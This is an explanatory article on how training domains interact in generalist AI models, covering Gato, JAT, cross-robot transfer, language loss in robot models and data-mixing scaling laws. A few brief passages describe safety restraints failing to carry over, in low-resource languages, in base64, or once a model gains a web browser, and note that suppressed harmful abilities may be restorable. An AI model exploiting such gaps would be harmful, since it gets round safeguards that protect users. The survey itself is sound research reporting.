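# How training domains interact in generalist AI models, and whether the risks grow with capability

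## Training domains, affordances and transfer: the background

Gato is a neural network that DeepMind, Alphabet's AI laboratory, described in May 2022. With one set of weights, it could chat, caption images, play Atari games and stack blocks with a robot arm. A model like this, trained on many kinds of data and used for many kinds of task, is called a generalist, while a specialist is trained on only one kind. The Gato paper, *A Generalist Agent* (2022), includes a model card, a short form that sets out a model's intended uses and known risks. In it, Reed, Żołna and colleagues described "the interaction of diverse training data domains and the different affordances faced in evaluation" as "poorly understood", and added that "potential ethical and safety risks arise as the generalist's capabilities grow".

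An affordance is an action that a setting makes available. A chat window lets a model write text, and a robot arm lets it move blocks. The card's wording therefore covers two kinds of interaction. Training on one domain can change what a model does in another, and the same training can have different results in a setting that allows different actions.

The card makes two claims, and either could be true without the other. The first is that the interaction is poorly understood, which later experiments could change. They had not done so by February 2026, when Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Domains Interact*, also used "poorly understood" to describe how a common training method behaves when the order of domains changes. The second claim is a prediction that risks arise as capabilities grow. To test it, researchers need models of different capability that have gone through comparable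 training. Reed and colleagues included no measurement with the prediction, but elsewhere in the paper they gave the example of a model that might carry the fighting it learned from arcade games into the wrong context.

### How many domains come to share one set of weights

A neural network is a long calculation with adjustable numbers called weights. Each weight sets how strongly one unit of the network affects another. Gato has about 1.2 billion weights.

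Training needs a measure of error, called the loss. For a model that predicts text, the loss on each word is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to that word before seeing it. A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69, and a probability of 0.01 gives a loss of 4.6. Reed and colleagues applied the same measure to button presses and robot movements after converting them into tokens, the numbered units that such a model takes as input and produces as output.

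The gradient is a list with one number for each weight: the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight went up slightly. A training step moves the weights a little way in the opposite direction:

θ_new = θ − η∇L(θ)

Here θ stands for all the weights, L for the loss and ∇L for its gradient. The learning rate η is a small number that the developers choose. Gato was trained for a million such steps, each using a batch of 512 sequences that mixed games, robotics, web text and the other domains, so each adjustment had to serve all of them. A few parts of a network may have a special job, such as the part of Gato that first processes images, but most of the weights are shared by all the domains. As a result, tasks "implicitly transfer information to each other" through repeated steps on the shared weights, according to *Efficiently Identifying Task Groupings for Multi-Task Learning* (Fifty,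 Amid and colleagues, 2021).

Training on one domain can help or harm another, as a hypothetical network with a single weight w shows. Suppose domain A has the loss (w − 1)², domain B has the loss (w − 3)², and the learning rate is 0.25. From w = 0, one step on A moves w to 0.5. This lowers A's loss from 1 to 0.25 and B's from 9 to 6.25, even though the step used no data from B. From w = 2, one step on A moves w to 1.5. A's loss again falls from 1 to 0.25, but B's rises from 1 to 2.25. The domains are the same in both cases, so the different effect on B is due to the starting value of w.

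The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the evidence on general-purpose AI, describes how developers train models in stages. In pretraining, the network processes billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound over weeks or months, which produces a base model with broad abilities. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller dataset, such as a collection of radiological images, to improve the model in that area. In reinforcement learning (RL), the network produces its own outputs instead of copying example answers. People or an automatic check score these outputs, and training makes high-scoring ones more likely. Automatic checks suit maths and code, where a program can verify the result. Some developers also use distillation, in which one model learns to reproduce another's outputs.

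Each training stage starts from the previous stage's final weights. Even a late stage that uses a tiny fraction of the data can therefore change what the model learned earlier.

### Terms

| Term | Meaning | Everyday example |
|---|---|---|
| Training domain | A body of training data or tasks with a common source, format or reward | A shelf of cookery books |
| Mixture | The set of domains in training and the share each receives | A school timetable with five hours of maths a week and one of music |
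| Affordance | An action that a setting makes available | An email account lets an assistant send messages, which a notepad does not |
| Transfer | A change in one domain caused by training on another; positive if it helps, negative if it harms | A pianist learns the organ faster than a beginner does |
| Interference | Negative transfer between domains trained together or one after another | A student who takes Spanish and Italian in the same term puts Italian endings on Spanish verbs |
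| Forgetting | Interference in which later training lowers performance on an earlier domain | A tennis player takes up squash, and the tennis backhand gets worse |
| Spillover | A behaviour trained in one domain or condition that appears where nobody trained it | A receptionist answers the phone at home with the company greeting |

Transfer from one task to another can differ from transfer in the reverse direction. Fifty and colleagues measure transfer by taking one training step on a first task and comparing the loss on a second task before and after. Their score is 1 minus the ratio of the new loss to the old. If the second task's loss falls from 2.0 to 1.9, the score is +0.05, and if it rises to 2.1, the score is −0.05. *Local Conflict, Targeted Repair* (2026) reports an asymmetry in a language model, where RL on question answering after maths lowered the maths results, but RL on maths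 after question answering left question answering largely stable.

Forgetting is measured as a drop in performance, but the underlying ability may remain. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (Anwar, Saparov and colleagues, 2024), a survey of open problems, notes that pretrained language models resist forgetting. When a model seems to have lost a skill in fine-tuning, a special prompt or a little further training can often restore it. This matters for safety because a harmful ability that no longer shows up in test results may still be there.

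### Why nobody can test every combination

The obvious way to understand an interaction is an ablation, in which researchers remove one ingredient of training, train again and measure what changes. But a model trained on many datasets has too many possible ablations to run them all. Reed and colleagues list 24 datasets for Gato, 16 for control tasks such as games and robotics and eight of text and images. These form 276 pairs (24 × 23 / 2) and about 16.8 million possible training sets (2²⁴ − 1), counting every combination of one or more datasets.

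Each full test needs a new training run, and Gato's took about four days on a block of 256 specialised chips. Running tests of that length one after another on the same hardware would take three years for the pairs and more than 180,000 years for all the groups. Small groups would need less training, so the estimate is high, but no plausible saving would make testing all the groups feasible. Reed and colleagues tried only a handful of reduced training sets, using a version of Gato with 364 million weights, less than a third of the full size. They described even repeating the full set of results with several models as "prohibitive". Costs have since risen, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of US dollars.

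The number 24 also depends on how one divides training into domains. Gato was trained on 604 tasks, and if each counted as a domain, there would be 182,106 pairs.

After choosing the datasets, developers must still choose their proportions. There are about 960 billion ways to divide a batch among 24 datasets in steps of 5%. If the model trains on one domain after another, the order adds further options. Yang and colleagues used RL to train a model with four billion weights on maths and science problems. Training on maths first gave 83% accuracy on maths and 41% on science, while training on science first gave 77% and 25%. Across the six possible orders of three domains, average accuracy ranged from about 56% to 70%. All these runs used one small model, so the exact figures may not carry over to others, but the differences are large enough to show that the choice of datasets alone does not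 determine the result.

Testing on a small model saves money, but the results may not hold for a larger one. In *Which Tasks Should Be Learned Together in Multi-task Learning?*, Standley, Zamir and colleagues (2019) trained a network on every one of the 31 groups that five image-analysis tasks can form, which would be impossible with as many tasks as Gato has. They then did the same with a larger network. Results for pairs of tasks on the small network had almost no correlation with results on the larger one (r = 0.08, where 1 would be perfect agreement). Training edge detection jointly with semantic segmentation, the labelling of each part of an image by what it shows, made edge detection 35% worse in the small network but 28% better in the larger one. Both figures are relative to a network trained on edge detection alone with half the computation. Joint training helped more often in the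 larger network, although some tasks still did worse. Both networks were tiny by present standards, with about 4 million and 16.5 million weights, and they handled only images. The results are a reason to check whether a small test predicts a large run, but they don't prove that it never does.

Developers rely on shortcuts anyway. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes trial runs with smaller models and less data, in which half the data comes from an established mixture and half from one new source. A team can test 24 new sources this way in 24 runs and catch some harmful interactions early, but it would miss any problem that appears only when two new sources are combined. Fifty and colleagues estimate interactions from a single run, in which they train all tasks together and record at each step how every task affects every other. On a set of indoor images, the groups they chose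 this way had a test loss 10% lower than a network trained on all the tasks. But their method estimates the effect of a larger group by averaging the effects of its pairs, and they show that even for simple loss functions, the partner with the better score can be the worse choice.

### Skills, unwanted behaviours and restraints

Whatever method they use, researchers have to decide what to look for. They can ask whether a skill gets better or worse, whether an unwanted behaviour spreads, and whether a wanted restraint fails to spread. The same model can do well on one of these and badly on another.

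Skills are the easiest to check because most of them have test scores. *Breaking Barriers* (2025), a study of RL applied after pretraining, found that gains carried over between maths and code, but it found little sign of them in less structured domains. *One Step, One Lead* (2026) reports that joint RL on several domains often produces uneven gains and can make training unstable. Average scores can hide some of this unevenness. *To Mix or To Merge* (2026) compares a model trained on several domains with one trained only on maths, using 30 competition problems and 64 attempts at each. The broader model did better on 16 problems, worse on 11 and equally well on three. Some of those differences may be chance, but a model can evidently do better overall while doing worse on many individual problems.

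An unwanted behaviour can spread from one training domain to another without changing any test score. The arcade fighting that worried Reed and colleagues would earn points in the game, and a test of image captions would not detect it. There is usually no test for such a behaviour outside its original domain, because nobody intended it to appear there. Finding it therefore depends on someone guessing what might have spread or a user noticing something odd.

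When developers train a model to follow a restraint, such as refusing to help with a crime, the danger is that the restraint won't carry over to every situation where it is needed. Developers do most fine-tuning in English, and Anwar and colleagues note that its effects tend to reach many other languages but can fail unpredictably in languages with little training data and in base64, a code that turns data into strings of letters and digits. A restraint may also fail to carry over when a model gains a new affordance. For example, a model could refuse a request in chat but carry it out once it has a web browser, even if its weights haven't changed.

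Growing capability could make these problems worse by making the interactions more common or stronger. The interactions could also stay as they are while their consequences grow, because a more capable model gets more tools and less supervision. Each possibility needs its own evidence. Anwar and colleagues cite work in which larger models forgot less, which would be an interaction that weakens with scale, but they caution that such studies covered image models and smaller language models. They also argue that affordances widen the area in which a failure can do damage, and they found "very limited work" on how that risk changes with the number of affordances or the ability of the model. Model size is also an imperfect measure of capability. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, recent improvements have come increasingly from training after pretraining and from extra computation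 during use, so two models of the same size can differ greatly in what they can do.

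## Gato, one network trained on 604 tasks

Gato does every task by predicting the next token in a sequence, and Reed and colleagues converted each kind of data into tokens in a different way.

### From torques and buttons to tokens

A standard program splits text into words and parts of words from a vocabulary of 32,000, numbered from 0 to 31,999. A button press in an Atari game is already a whole number from 0 to 1,023. The ranges overlap, so the number 17 can stand for a piece of text or a button press, and only the rest of the sequence shows which.

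Joint torques, the turning forces at a robot's joints, vary continuously. The method divides the range from −1 to 1 into 1,024 equal bins and numbers them from 32,000 to 33,023, so a torque of 0.3 becomes token 32,665. Sensor readings can lie outside that range, and a formula compresses them first:

F(x) = sgn(x) × log(100|x| + 1) / log(25,601)

Here x is the reading and sgn(x) is its sign. A reading of 1 becomes 0.45 and a reading of 100 becomes 0.91, so large values fit in a narrow range while small ones stay distinct.

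The program cuts each image into squares of 16 by 16 pixels, and a small image-processing network turns each square into one item of the sequence. An image of 80 by 64 pixels therefore gives 20 items. In a game or robot task, the sequence lists what the agent observed at one moment, then a separator, then the action it took, and repeats this order for each later moment.

The loss counts only text and actions, so Gato isn't trained to predict what it will see next. Most of the actions came from specialist agents trained with RL. Reed and colleagues found it effective to keep only episodes that scored at least 80% as high as the expert. Gato itself learned only by imitation, without receiving rewards for its own play.

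### A demonstration in place of a task name

Tasks within a domain can share the same robot body, kind of observations and set of actions. Gato receives no task name, so it needs some other clue to identify the task. In training, a quarter of the sequences began with a prompt, which was an excerpt from an episode in which the same expert did the same task. Half of these prompts came from the end of the episode, where the goal is often visible. In tests, the prompt was the start of a successful demonstration.

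Gato can process only 1,024 tokens at once, and a single image can use more than a hundred, so some demonstrations cover only a few moments. In early trials in new environments, prompting Gato with a demonstration did not significantly improve its performance compared with no prompt. The prompt helps select a behaviour Gato has already learned, and a new task requires fine-tuning.

### How much of each domain Gato saw

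Control data from games, simulated bodies and robots made up 85.3% of Gato's training sequences, and text and images made up the other 14.7%. Within these totals, the developers sampled the domains roughly evenly, with some extra weight for larger and better datasets.

As a result, some data was repeated far more than other data. Training used about 524 billion tokens in total. The 51 standard Atari games make up less than 0.1% of the control tokens but 9.5% of the training, so Gato was trained on them about 40 times over. A dataset of simulated bodies with randomly altered physics has 791 billion tokens but made up 3% of the training, so Gato was trained on only about a fiftieth of it.

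Gato reached at least half the expert's score on more than 450 tasks. Its average score was 93% of the expert's in BabyAI, a set of instruction-following tasks on a grid, but 31% in the standard Atari games. These averages are not enough to tell whether training on other domains lowered the Atari score or Atari is simply harder to imitate.

### What pretraining did for four new tasks

To test how the choice of pretraining data affects learning on new tasks, Reed and colleagues left four tasks out of pretraining, then fine-tuned models on them using between one and 1,000 demonstrations. They compared four models with 364 million weights each: one pretrained on all the data, one only on data from the new task's domain, one only on text and images, and one not pretrained.

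| New task | Best starting point | Text and images alone, compared with no pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| Cartpole: swing a pole upright on a simulated cart | All data, followed by same domain only | No benefit |
| Assembly: put parts together with a simulated arm | All data, by a smaller margin | Harmful |
| DM Lab: collect apples in the right order in a 3D world | Same domain only came close to the maximum, and all data added nothing visible | Helpful |
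| Atari boxing | No pretraining | Harmful |

Cartpole and assembly gave the network numerical readings instead of pictures, which may be why pretraining on captions and photographs didn't help. DM Lab's scenes look fairly natural, so a network that had learned to describe photographs could plausibly reuse some of what it had learned. The proposed explanation for boxing is that the game looks unlike the other data. But pretraining on the other Atari games didn't help either, which suggests that two tasks can be assigned to the same domain and still share little that a network can use. Nobody tested these explanations by changing the pictures and training again.

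The four results come from one task per domain and one pretrained network per condition. Each fine-tuning result is the mean over three random draws of demonstrations, which reduces chance variation from the choice of demonstrations but not from pretraining. The recorded score was the best running average during fine-tuning, which can overstate the performance of an unstable run.

In a similar ablation on simulated block stacking, the model pretrained only on stacking did best overall, and it matched a strong baseline after fine-tuning on a single episode. A model pretrained only on a set of simulated bodies also beat the one pretrained on all the data, both before fine-tuning and after extensive fine-tuning. Gato's text data apparently helped little with stacking at this model size.

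On the real arm, the full model did benefit greatly from pretraining. Its pretraining data included a great deal of block stacking, always red on blue, and the new task was to stack blue on green. After fine-tuning on 500 new demonstrations and some simulated ones, it succeeded 60% of the time, compared with 0.5% for a baseline trained from scratch. This gain may have come from the earlier stacking data, with no contribution from games or text.

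### The Atari specialist and a fairer comparison

DeepMind also trained a specialist on the 51 standard Atari games, using Gato's architecture and the same number of weights, 1.18 billion. The specialist beat the average human on 44 games, while Gato did so on 23. In the other seven games, even the experts that produced the training data had scored below the human average.

Extra practice on Atari could explain the whole gap of 21 games, even though it looks like interference from the other domains. Atari supplied all of the specialist's training data but only 9.5% of Gato's, or 19.5% counting a second set of Atari games. Reed and colleagues don't give the length of the specialist's training, but if it was as long as Gato's, the specialist went over each standard game about ten times as often.

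A fair test would vary only whether the other domains are present, keeping the model size, the Atari episodes, the number of passes over them and the learning-rate schedule fixed. For example, a specialist could train for a million steps on batches of 49 Atari sequences, the number in an average Gato batch. If it still beat the human average on 44 games, the other domains would explain Gato's lower result, but if it did so on only about 23, the cause would be too little Atari training. Each version would need several runs, because two networks trained on identical data can differ by chance.

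Developers with a fixed budget may care more about how the generalist and the specialist compare when both get the same total amount of training. That comparison would show which is better at Atari for the money, but it wouldn't explain the difference.

### Three sizes of Gato

The need to control a robot arm in real time limited Gato's size. The arm needed a command every 0.05 seconds, and a model with 1.18 billion weights already took about 0.01 seconds too long. Reed and colleagues also trained smaller versions, with 79 million and 364 million weights. After the same number of training tokens, the larger models scored higher on average across the control domains. They also tended to need fewer demonstrations when fine-tuned on simulated stacking, although the 364-million-weight model got worse when it had only one.

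Larger models performed better on average, but this could have happened whether or not interference shrank. The ablations of training data used only the 364-million-weight model. Measuring how size affects interference would have required comparing a generalist with a matched specialist at each size.

### Could arcade fighting reach a robot?

Reed and colleagues worried that fighting learned from arcade games could turn up in other tasks, but they reported no case of this and did not test for it. The boxing result gives some reason to doubt that it would happen in Gato. Playing other Atari games did not help with boxing, so transfer from boxing to a robot arm seems unlikely. The arm also uses different tokens, so a copied series of button presses would not produce a blow. A more abstract tendency could still carry over, such as pushing aside whatever blocks the way.

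Two years later, *Jack of All Trades, Master of Some, a Multi-Purpose Transformer Agent* (Gallouédec, Beeching and colleagues, 2024) introduced JAT, an open model of the same kind with about a sixth as many weights as Gato. JAT beat the average human on 21 of 57 Atari games and reached 99% of the expert's score in BabyAI. Gallouédec and colleagues repeated the concern about aggression transferring from games, but added that "no work to our knowledge actually demonstrates this transfer". They did not test for it themselves. They suspected that BabyAI's tasks help one another, because the model mastered them so early in training, but said they had no proof.

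More ordinarily, a behaviour may appear in the wrong place because the model mistakes one task for another. An imitator like Gato takes its own earlier actions as input, so if two tasks look alike and its first few actions happen to suit the wrong one, its later actions may too. Gato's prompt includes a demonstration partly to prevent this. JAT works without one and usually identifies the task from its observations, but it completely failed to learn some simulated-arm tasks, including basketball. Gallouédec and colleagues think it may have been unable to tell which task it faced, since all the tasks in that set have observations and actions of the same form.

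They did measure one interaction directly, between learning to act and learning to predict what the agent will see next. Their loss was

L = κ × L_obs + (1 − κ) × L_act

where L_obs is the error on observations, L_act is the error on actions, and κ sets the balance. On six tasks, the average score rose from 94.5% of the expert's with κ = 0 to 99.1% with κ = 0.005, while κ = 0.5 appeared to hinder learning. The same extra lesson can therefore help or harm depending on its weight, although six tasks say little about where the best balance lies in a larger mixture.

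### Skills that pass from one robot to another

Before JAT, researchers had shown a narrower kind of transfer, between robot arms. O'Neill, Rehman and colleagues (2023), in *Open X-Embodiment*, pooled more than a million recorded movements from 22 kinds of robot and trained models on data from nine robot arms. They tested one of these arms, the Google Robot, on skills that appeared only in data from another, the WidowX. A model trained only on the Google Robot's movements succeeded in 27.3% of trials, while a model trained on data from all nine arms succeeded in 75.8%. When the researchers retrained the nine-arm model without the main WidowX dataset, its success rate fell to 42.8%.

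That ablation is better evidence than Gato's Atari comparison because it removes the suspected source of the skills and keeps most of the other training data. It also shows a useful form of the transfer that Reed and colleagues feared, since one robot performed actions that only another had practised. However, the two arms resembled each other much more than either resembles an Atari game, and the trials tested only useful skills.

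Size made a large difference. Where a robot already had plenty of its own data, O'Neill and colleagues found the following success rates:

| Model | Weights | Training data | WidowX, Stanford | WidowX, Berkeley | Google Robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RT-1 | 35 million | The tested robot's dataset | 40% | 30% | 92% |
| RT-1-X | 35 million | Nine robot arms | 27% | 27% | 73% |
| RT-2-X | 55 billion | Nine robot arms, web images and text | 50% | 30% | 91% |

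The small model, RT-1-X, got worse when it had to control nine robot arms. The large one did about as well as the single-robot model or better, but it also had a different design and had been trained on web data. On small datasets, even RT-1-X beat the original lab's own method in four of five cases, so whether training on several robots helps or hurts depends on how much data a robot starts with as well as on the model.

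The results on skills learned from WidowX data give a cleaner comparison, because the two versions of the model had the same design and training data. The version with five billion weights succeeded 14.5% of the time and the version with 55 billion succeeded 75.8% of the time, so transfer between domains grew with size. Transfer of unwanted behaviour could also grow with size, but nobody measured that here.

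Web data was also essential in these models. A five-billion-weight version trained first on web data performed 48.7% of the borrowed skills, while one trained only on robot data performed none. In Gato, by contrast, text and images alone harmed performance on the assembly task. The later models were larger, and they wrote robot actions as text, which may have made it easier to reuse what they had learned. O'Neill and colleagues offered no rule for predicting when positive transfer will occur.

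### Robot training that erases language

Many newer robot generalists begin as vision-language models, which answer questions about images, and then learn from recordings of robots to become vision-language-action models (VLAs). This training often weakens their original abilities. *Bring Back Language to Actions* (Aissi, Sigaud and colleagues, 2026) compared PaliGemma, a vision-language model with three billion weights, with π0-FAST and π0.5, two robot models built on it. On a test of questions about photographs, PaliGemma scored 53.8%, π0-FAST 9.9% and π0.5 8.2%. π0.5's score is surprising because its robot training included language tasks.

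Yu, Lian and colleagues (2026), in *TwinBrainVLA*, measured the decline during training. On POPE, a test of whether a model sees objects that aren't in a picture, Qwen3-VL's score fell from 88.87% to 0.04% after training on robot data alone. Mixing in an equal amount of general question answering did not prevent a steep fall. POPE's questions are yes-or-no, so a model that guessed would get about half of them right. A score near zero therefore suggests that the model had stopped giving usable answers, though it may still have recognised much of what was in the pictures. The captions that Aissi and colleagues collected support this interpretation, because π0.5 still produced relevant words such as "Kitchen pan" but no longer formed a coherent description.

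One set of weights can support both answering questions about photographs and controlling a robot, so lack of room in the network does not explain the loss. Aissi and colleagues took the difference between the weights of π0.5 and PaliGemma, split it into many components and learned how much of each to keep. The merged model scored 48.7% on the photograph questions and succeeded in 88% to 93% of robot trials across three sets of tasks, against 88% to 96% for π0.5. Ordinary robot training did not produce such weights, and neither did simple averaging. An equal blend of PaliGemma and π0-FAST scored 21.7% on the questions and failed every robot trial.

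Yu and colleagues avoid the conflict by keeping a frozen copy of the original model beside a trainable copy that can use the frozen one's internal results. This raised average success on four simulated tasks from 52.5% to 58.4% with a base model of three billion weights. A single network with seven billion weights reached only 44.8%, so the gain probably doesn't come from the pair's greater size. The method requires a second network, and it protects language ability by no longer sharing all the weights.

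The form of the robot data may matter too. In *Actions as Language*, Hancock, Wu and colleagues (2025) attribute the forgetting to the mismatch between web data and robot data, and they reduce that mismatch by describing each movement in ordinary words. They train with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small set of added weights. They report that the model learns to control a robot without catastrophic forgetting and without further training on web data.

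Some robot models forget very little, at least when one robot task follows another. *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2026) reports this finding. To examine what it depends on, Hu, Shim and colleagues (2026), in *Simple Recipe Works*, used RL with LoRA to train a VLA with seven billion weights on a series of simulated tasks. Success on earlier tasks fell by an average of 0.3 percentage points. It fell by 78.7 points when they replaced RL with imitation of demonstrations, and by 40.9 points when they used RL without LoRA.

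Hu and colleagues explain the benefit of RL by where the actions come from. Imitation raises the probability of whatever the demonstration contains, even an action the model would almost never choose, and this can require a large change to the weights. RL scores actions the model itself produced, so its behaviour tends to shift more gradually. Their results are compatible with the collapse of language in other robot models, because those models mostly learned by imitation, and Hu and colleagues tested earlier and unfamiliar robot tasks but not conversation or questions about images.

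Their smallest network, with 12 million weights, lost 11.4 points to forgetting. That figure understates the damage, because the network's final success rate was only 13.1%, which left little room for a further drop. They also estimated, on a scale from 0 to 1, how strongly each new task's gradient disturbed weights that mattered for earlier training. The value was 0.16 for the small network and 0.02 for the large one. This fits the idea that larger networks have more room to learn without overwriting earlier learning, but the two networks also differed in design and pretraining, so size may not be the only cause.

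## Predicting the effect of a pretraining mixture

Like Gato's developers, developers of large language models must choose how much of the training data comes from each domain, such as web text, code, maths and books. A larger share of code means a smaller share of something else. Developers can usually afford the full training run only once. *Scaling Laws for Optimal Data Mixtures* (Shukor, Bethune and colleagues, 2025) describes trial and error as the standard way to choose a mixture, and notes that it becomes impractical at large scale.

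Developers can choose a mixture with almost no compute by giving every domain the same share, or by making each domain's share proportional to the amount of data available. Chen, Miao and colleagues (2026) report in their survey, *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining*, that both rules are still strong baselines, although other methods often find better mixtures.

The main alternative is to train small models on many mixtures, fit a formula to their losses and use it to predict the loss for untried mixtures. *RegMix* (Liu, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) does this, then uses the best predicted mixture for a run with orders of magnitude more computation. The method relies on the ranking of mixtures being much the same for small and large models.

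### The exponential law

Ye, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Laws*, began with two domains, code from GitHub and ordinary web pages. They trained models with 70 million and 160 million weights on five mixtures of the two. Once they had subtracted a constant from the loss on a domain, the logarithm of the remainder fell in a straight line as that domain's share rose. They extended this pattern to any number of domains:

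L_i(r) = c_i + k_i × exp(Σ_j t_ij r_j)

Here L_i is the loss on domain i, and r_j is the share of domain j in training. The constant c_i is the part of the loss that changing the mixture cannot remove, and k_i scales the rest. Each t_ij describes how training on domain j affects the loss on domain i. The coefficients apply to one model size and one amount of training.

As an invented example, suppose that for the loss on code, c = 1.0 and k = 1.5, and the coefficients are −2.0 for code, −0.3 for maths and +0.1 for web text. The formula then gives these predictions:

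| Code | Maths | Web | Sum in the exponent | Predicted code loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10% | 70% | −0.36 | 2.05 |
| 20% | 30% | 50% | −0.44 | 1.97 |
| 40% | 10% | 50% | −0.78 | 1.69 |

Moving 20 points of the mixture from web text to maths lowers the code loss from 2.05 to 1.97, even though the share of code stays the same. Moving those points to code instead lowers the loss much further.

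Only the differences between the coefficients t_ij matter, because the shares always add up to 1. If all three coefficients in the example rise by 0.3 and k falls to about 1.11, every prediction stays the same, but the coefficient for maths becomes zero. Ye and colleagues interpret a negative t_ij as a sign that domain j helps with domain i, but the fit can only show that maths helps with code more than the web text it replaces does, not that maths helps in any absolute sense.

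Ye and colleagues tested the formula by training models on 32 mixtures of GitHub code, books and web pages. They fitted the coefficients to 24 mixtures and predicted the results for the other eight. The average error was 0.037 for code, compared with 0.88 from guessing the middle of the observed range, and below 0.01 for books and web pages. In another experiment with five broad domains, most pairs had little effect on each other, but dialogue improved performance on internet text, and symbolic data such as code and maths harmed performance on prose.

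Other researchers have checked the exponential formula, with mixed results. *Aioli* (2024), a comparison of mixing methods, reports an average R² of 0.991 across six sets of data, where 1 would be a perfect fit. Shukor and colleagues ran a harder test, fitting several formulas to 25 mixtures and using them to predict results for 59 others. Their own formula usually had smaller errors than the exponential one.

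### From small models to the full run

A developer needs the mixing law's coefficients for the large model, but fitting them directly would require many large training runs. Ye and colleagues instead trained models with 70 million to 410 million weights on 20 mixtures. For each mixture, they fitted one curve to predict how loss changes with longer training and another to predict how it changes with a larger model. They then fitted the mixing law to the predicted losses and used it to choose a mixture for a model with one billion weights and 100 billion training tokens.

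The new mixture matched the final performance of a standard one in 73% of the training steps. By the end of training, it had reached a loss that the standard mixture would have needed 48% more steps to reach. The 48% is an extrapolation, because nobody ran the standard mixture for that long.

This procedure can also limit forgetting. Ye and colleagues took a model trained on general text and continued training it on a mixture of that text and Python code. They used results from four mixtures to predict the largest share of Python that would leave the loss on general text unchanged, then confirmed the prediction with a training run at that share.

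Errors can build up when one fitted curve feeds into the next, as Chen and colleagues point out. *Capacity-Aware Mixture Law Enables Efficient LLM Data Optimization* (2026) proposes a single formula that includes both the mixture and the model size. Shukor and colleagues also include the amount of training data, and Chen and colleagues describe two versions of their approach. With N for the number of weights and D for the number of training tokens, the additive law is

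L = E(r) + A/N^α + B/D^β

and the joint law is

L = E(r) + A(r)/N^α(r) + B(r)/D^β(r)

Under the additive law, the mixture changes only the first term, the level towards which the loss falls. The gap in loss between two mixtures is the same at every scale, so the best mixture for a small model is also best for a large one. Under the joint law, the mixture also affects how much the model gains from extra weights or data. The ranking of mixtures can then change with scale, but the formula has more coefficients, and fitting them takes more training runs.

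In an invented example that ignores model size, a mixture rich in code has a loss of 2.0 + 5/√D, with D in billions of tokens, and one rich in web text has a loss of 1.9 + 7/√D. The code-rich mixture has the lower loss at 100 billion tokens (2.5 against 2.6), but the web-rich mixture has the lower loss at 10,000 billion (1.97 against 2.05). Chen and colleagues describe the same pattern in practice. Code and maths speed up learning when data is limited, and more varied web text can become more important as the amount of data grows. Ye and colleagues also cite evidence that the ranking changes with scale, which is why they extrapolate the losses instead of copying the best small-model mixture.

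### Pairs of domains that help each other

The exponential law has no separate term for a benefit that appears only when two domains are both present. In *Domain-Aware Scaling Laws Uncover Data Synergy*, Hamidieh, Mackey and Alvarez-Melis (2026) looked for such benefits in 52 existing open models with 70 million to 20 billion weights. They sorted the models' training data into eight domains, including books, code, maths, science and web text, and compared results on 11 benchmarks.

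The simplest formula uses only the model's size and its total number of training tokens. A second formula also lets each domain change how quickly more data lowers the loss on each benchmark. A third adds a coefficient for every pair of domains. Each pair's contribution depends mainly on the scarcer domain and disappears if either is missing.

Knowing the mixture made predictions much more accurate on programming tests. On HumanEval, in which a model writes short programs, predictions from model size and token count alone had an R² of 0.41 on models left out of the fit. Adding the domain mixture raised it to 0.92. In one set of models, removing code from the mixture cut the exponent for data on HumanEval from 0.45 to 0.18. With these exponents, doubling the data would reduce the part of the loss that depends on data by 12% without code, compared with 27% with it.

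The strongest positive pairs were code with science (+2.55) and code with maths (+2.40), while maths with books was the clearest negative pair. However, adding the pair terms raised the median R² across the benchmarks only from 0.906 to 0.912, so most of the predictive accuracy came from knowing which domains were present.

The estimates also describe only associations, as Hamidieh and colleagues stress, because they come mostly from models that other developers built for their own purposes. On HumanEval, the coefficient was +1.34 for maths data and +0.47 for code, which taken literally would mean that maths helps programming more than code does. But the controlled comparisons included models without code and models without both code and maths, which makes it hard to separate the effects of maths and code.

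Hamidieh and colleagues tested their predictions by training new models on the mixtures their formula ranked best and worst for three benchmarks. GSM8K consists of maths word problems, and IFEval tests whether a model follows instructions. The results are in bits per byte, a form of loss, so lower is better.

| Benchmark | Weights | Equal shares | Predicted best | Predicted worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
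| HumanEval | 30 million | 1.268 | 1.110 | 1.503 |
| HumanEval | 150 million | 0.868 | 0.721 | 1.058 |
| GSM8K | 30 million | 1.818 | 1.779 | 1.935 |
| GSM8K | 150 million | 1.643 | 1.402 | 1.591 |
| IFEval | 30 million | 1.451 | 1.513 | 1.551 |
| IFEval | 150 million | 1.366 | 1.324 | 1.365 |

The predicted best mixture beat the predicted worst in all six comparisons. But a mixture with equal shares did better than the predicted best for the smaller model on IFEval, and worse than the predicted worst for the larger model on GSM8K. The formula is therefore more reliable for ranking very different mixtures than for finding the best one. These predictions used only the effects of single domains, so the experiment did not test the pair terms. Hamidieh and colleagues also leave open whether the same pairs help each other in fine-tuning or RL.

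### Why such formulas work

*Explaining Data Mixing Scaling Laws* (Dai and Zheng, 2026) proposes a reason why one domain's loss depends on the shares of the others. In this account, all domains share some common skills, such as basic grammar, and each also has rarer skills of its own. A model can learn only a limited number of skills, so learning one domain's rarer skills leaves less room for another's. The model learns those that most reduce its overall training loss, and raising a domain's share increases how much its skills reduce that loss.

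As a simplified example, suppose a model can learn 100 specialised skills, and its loss on each domain is 1 divided by the number of that domain's skills it has learned. Total loss is lowest when the 100 skills are divided in proportion to the square root of each domain's share of the data. With 20% code, 40% maths and 40% books, the model learns about 26 code skills. If maths replaces the books, it learns about 33, and the code loss falls by 22%, even though code is still 20% of the data.

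If the model could learn 1,000 skills, the percentage would be the same, but the absolute difference in loss would be a tenth as large. This kind of competition therefore harms a larger model less. This is consistent with O'Neill and colleagues' robot results, where joint training hurt the small model but mostly not the large one.

In practice, the best training mixture often differs from the mixture on which developers want the model to do well. The two would be identical if competition between domains were the only effect. Dai and Zheng explain the difference with a second term, which falls as the model sees more examples from a domain. Domains that are harder to learn need more examples, so the best mixture gives them extra weight.

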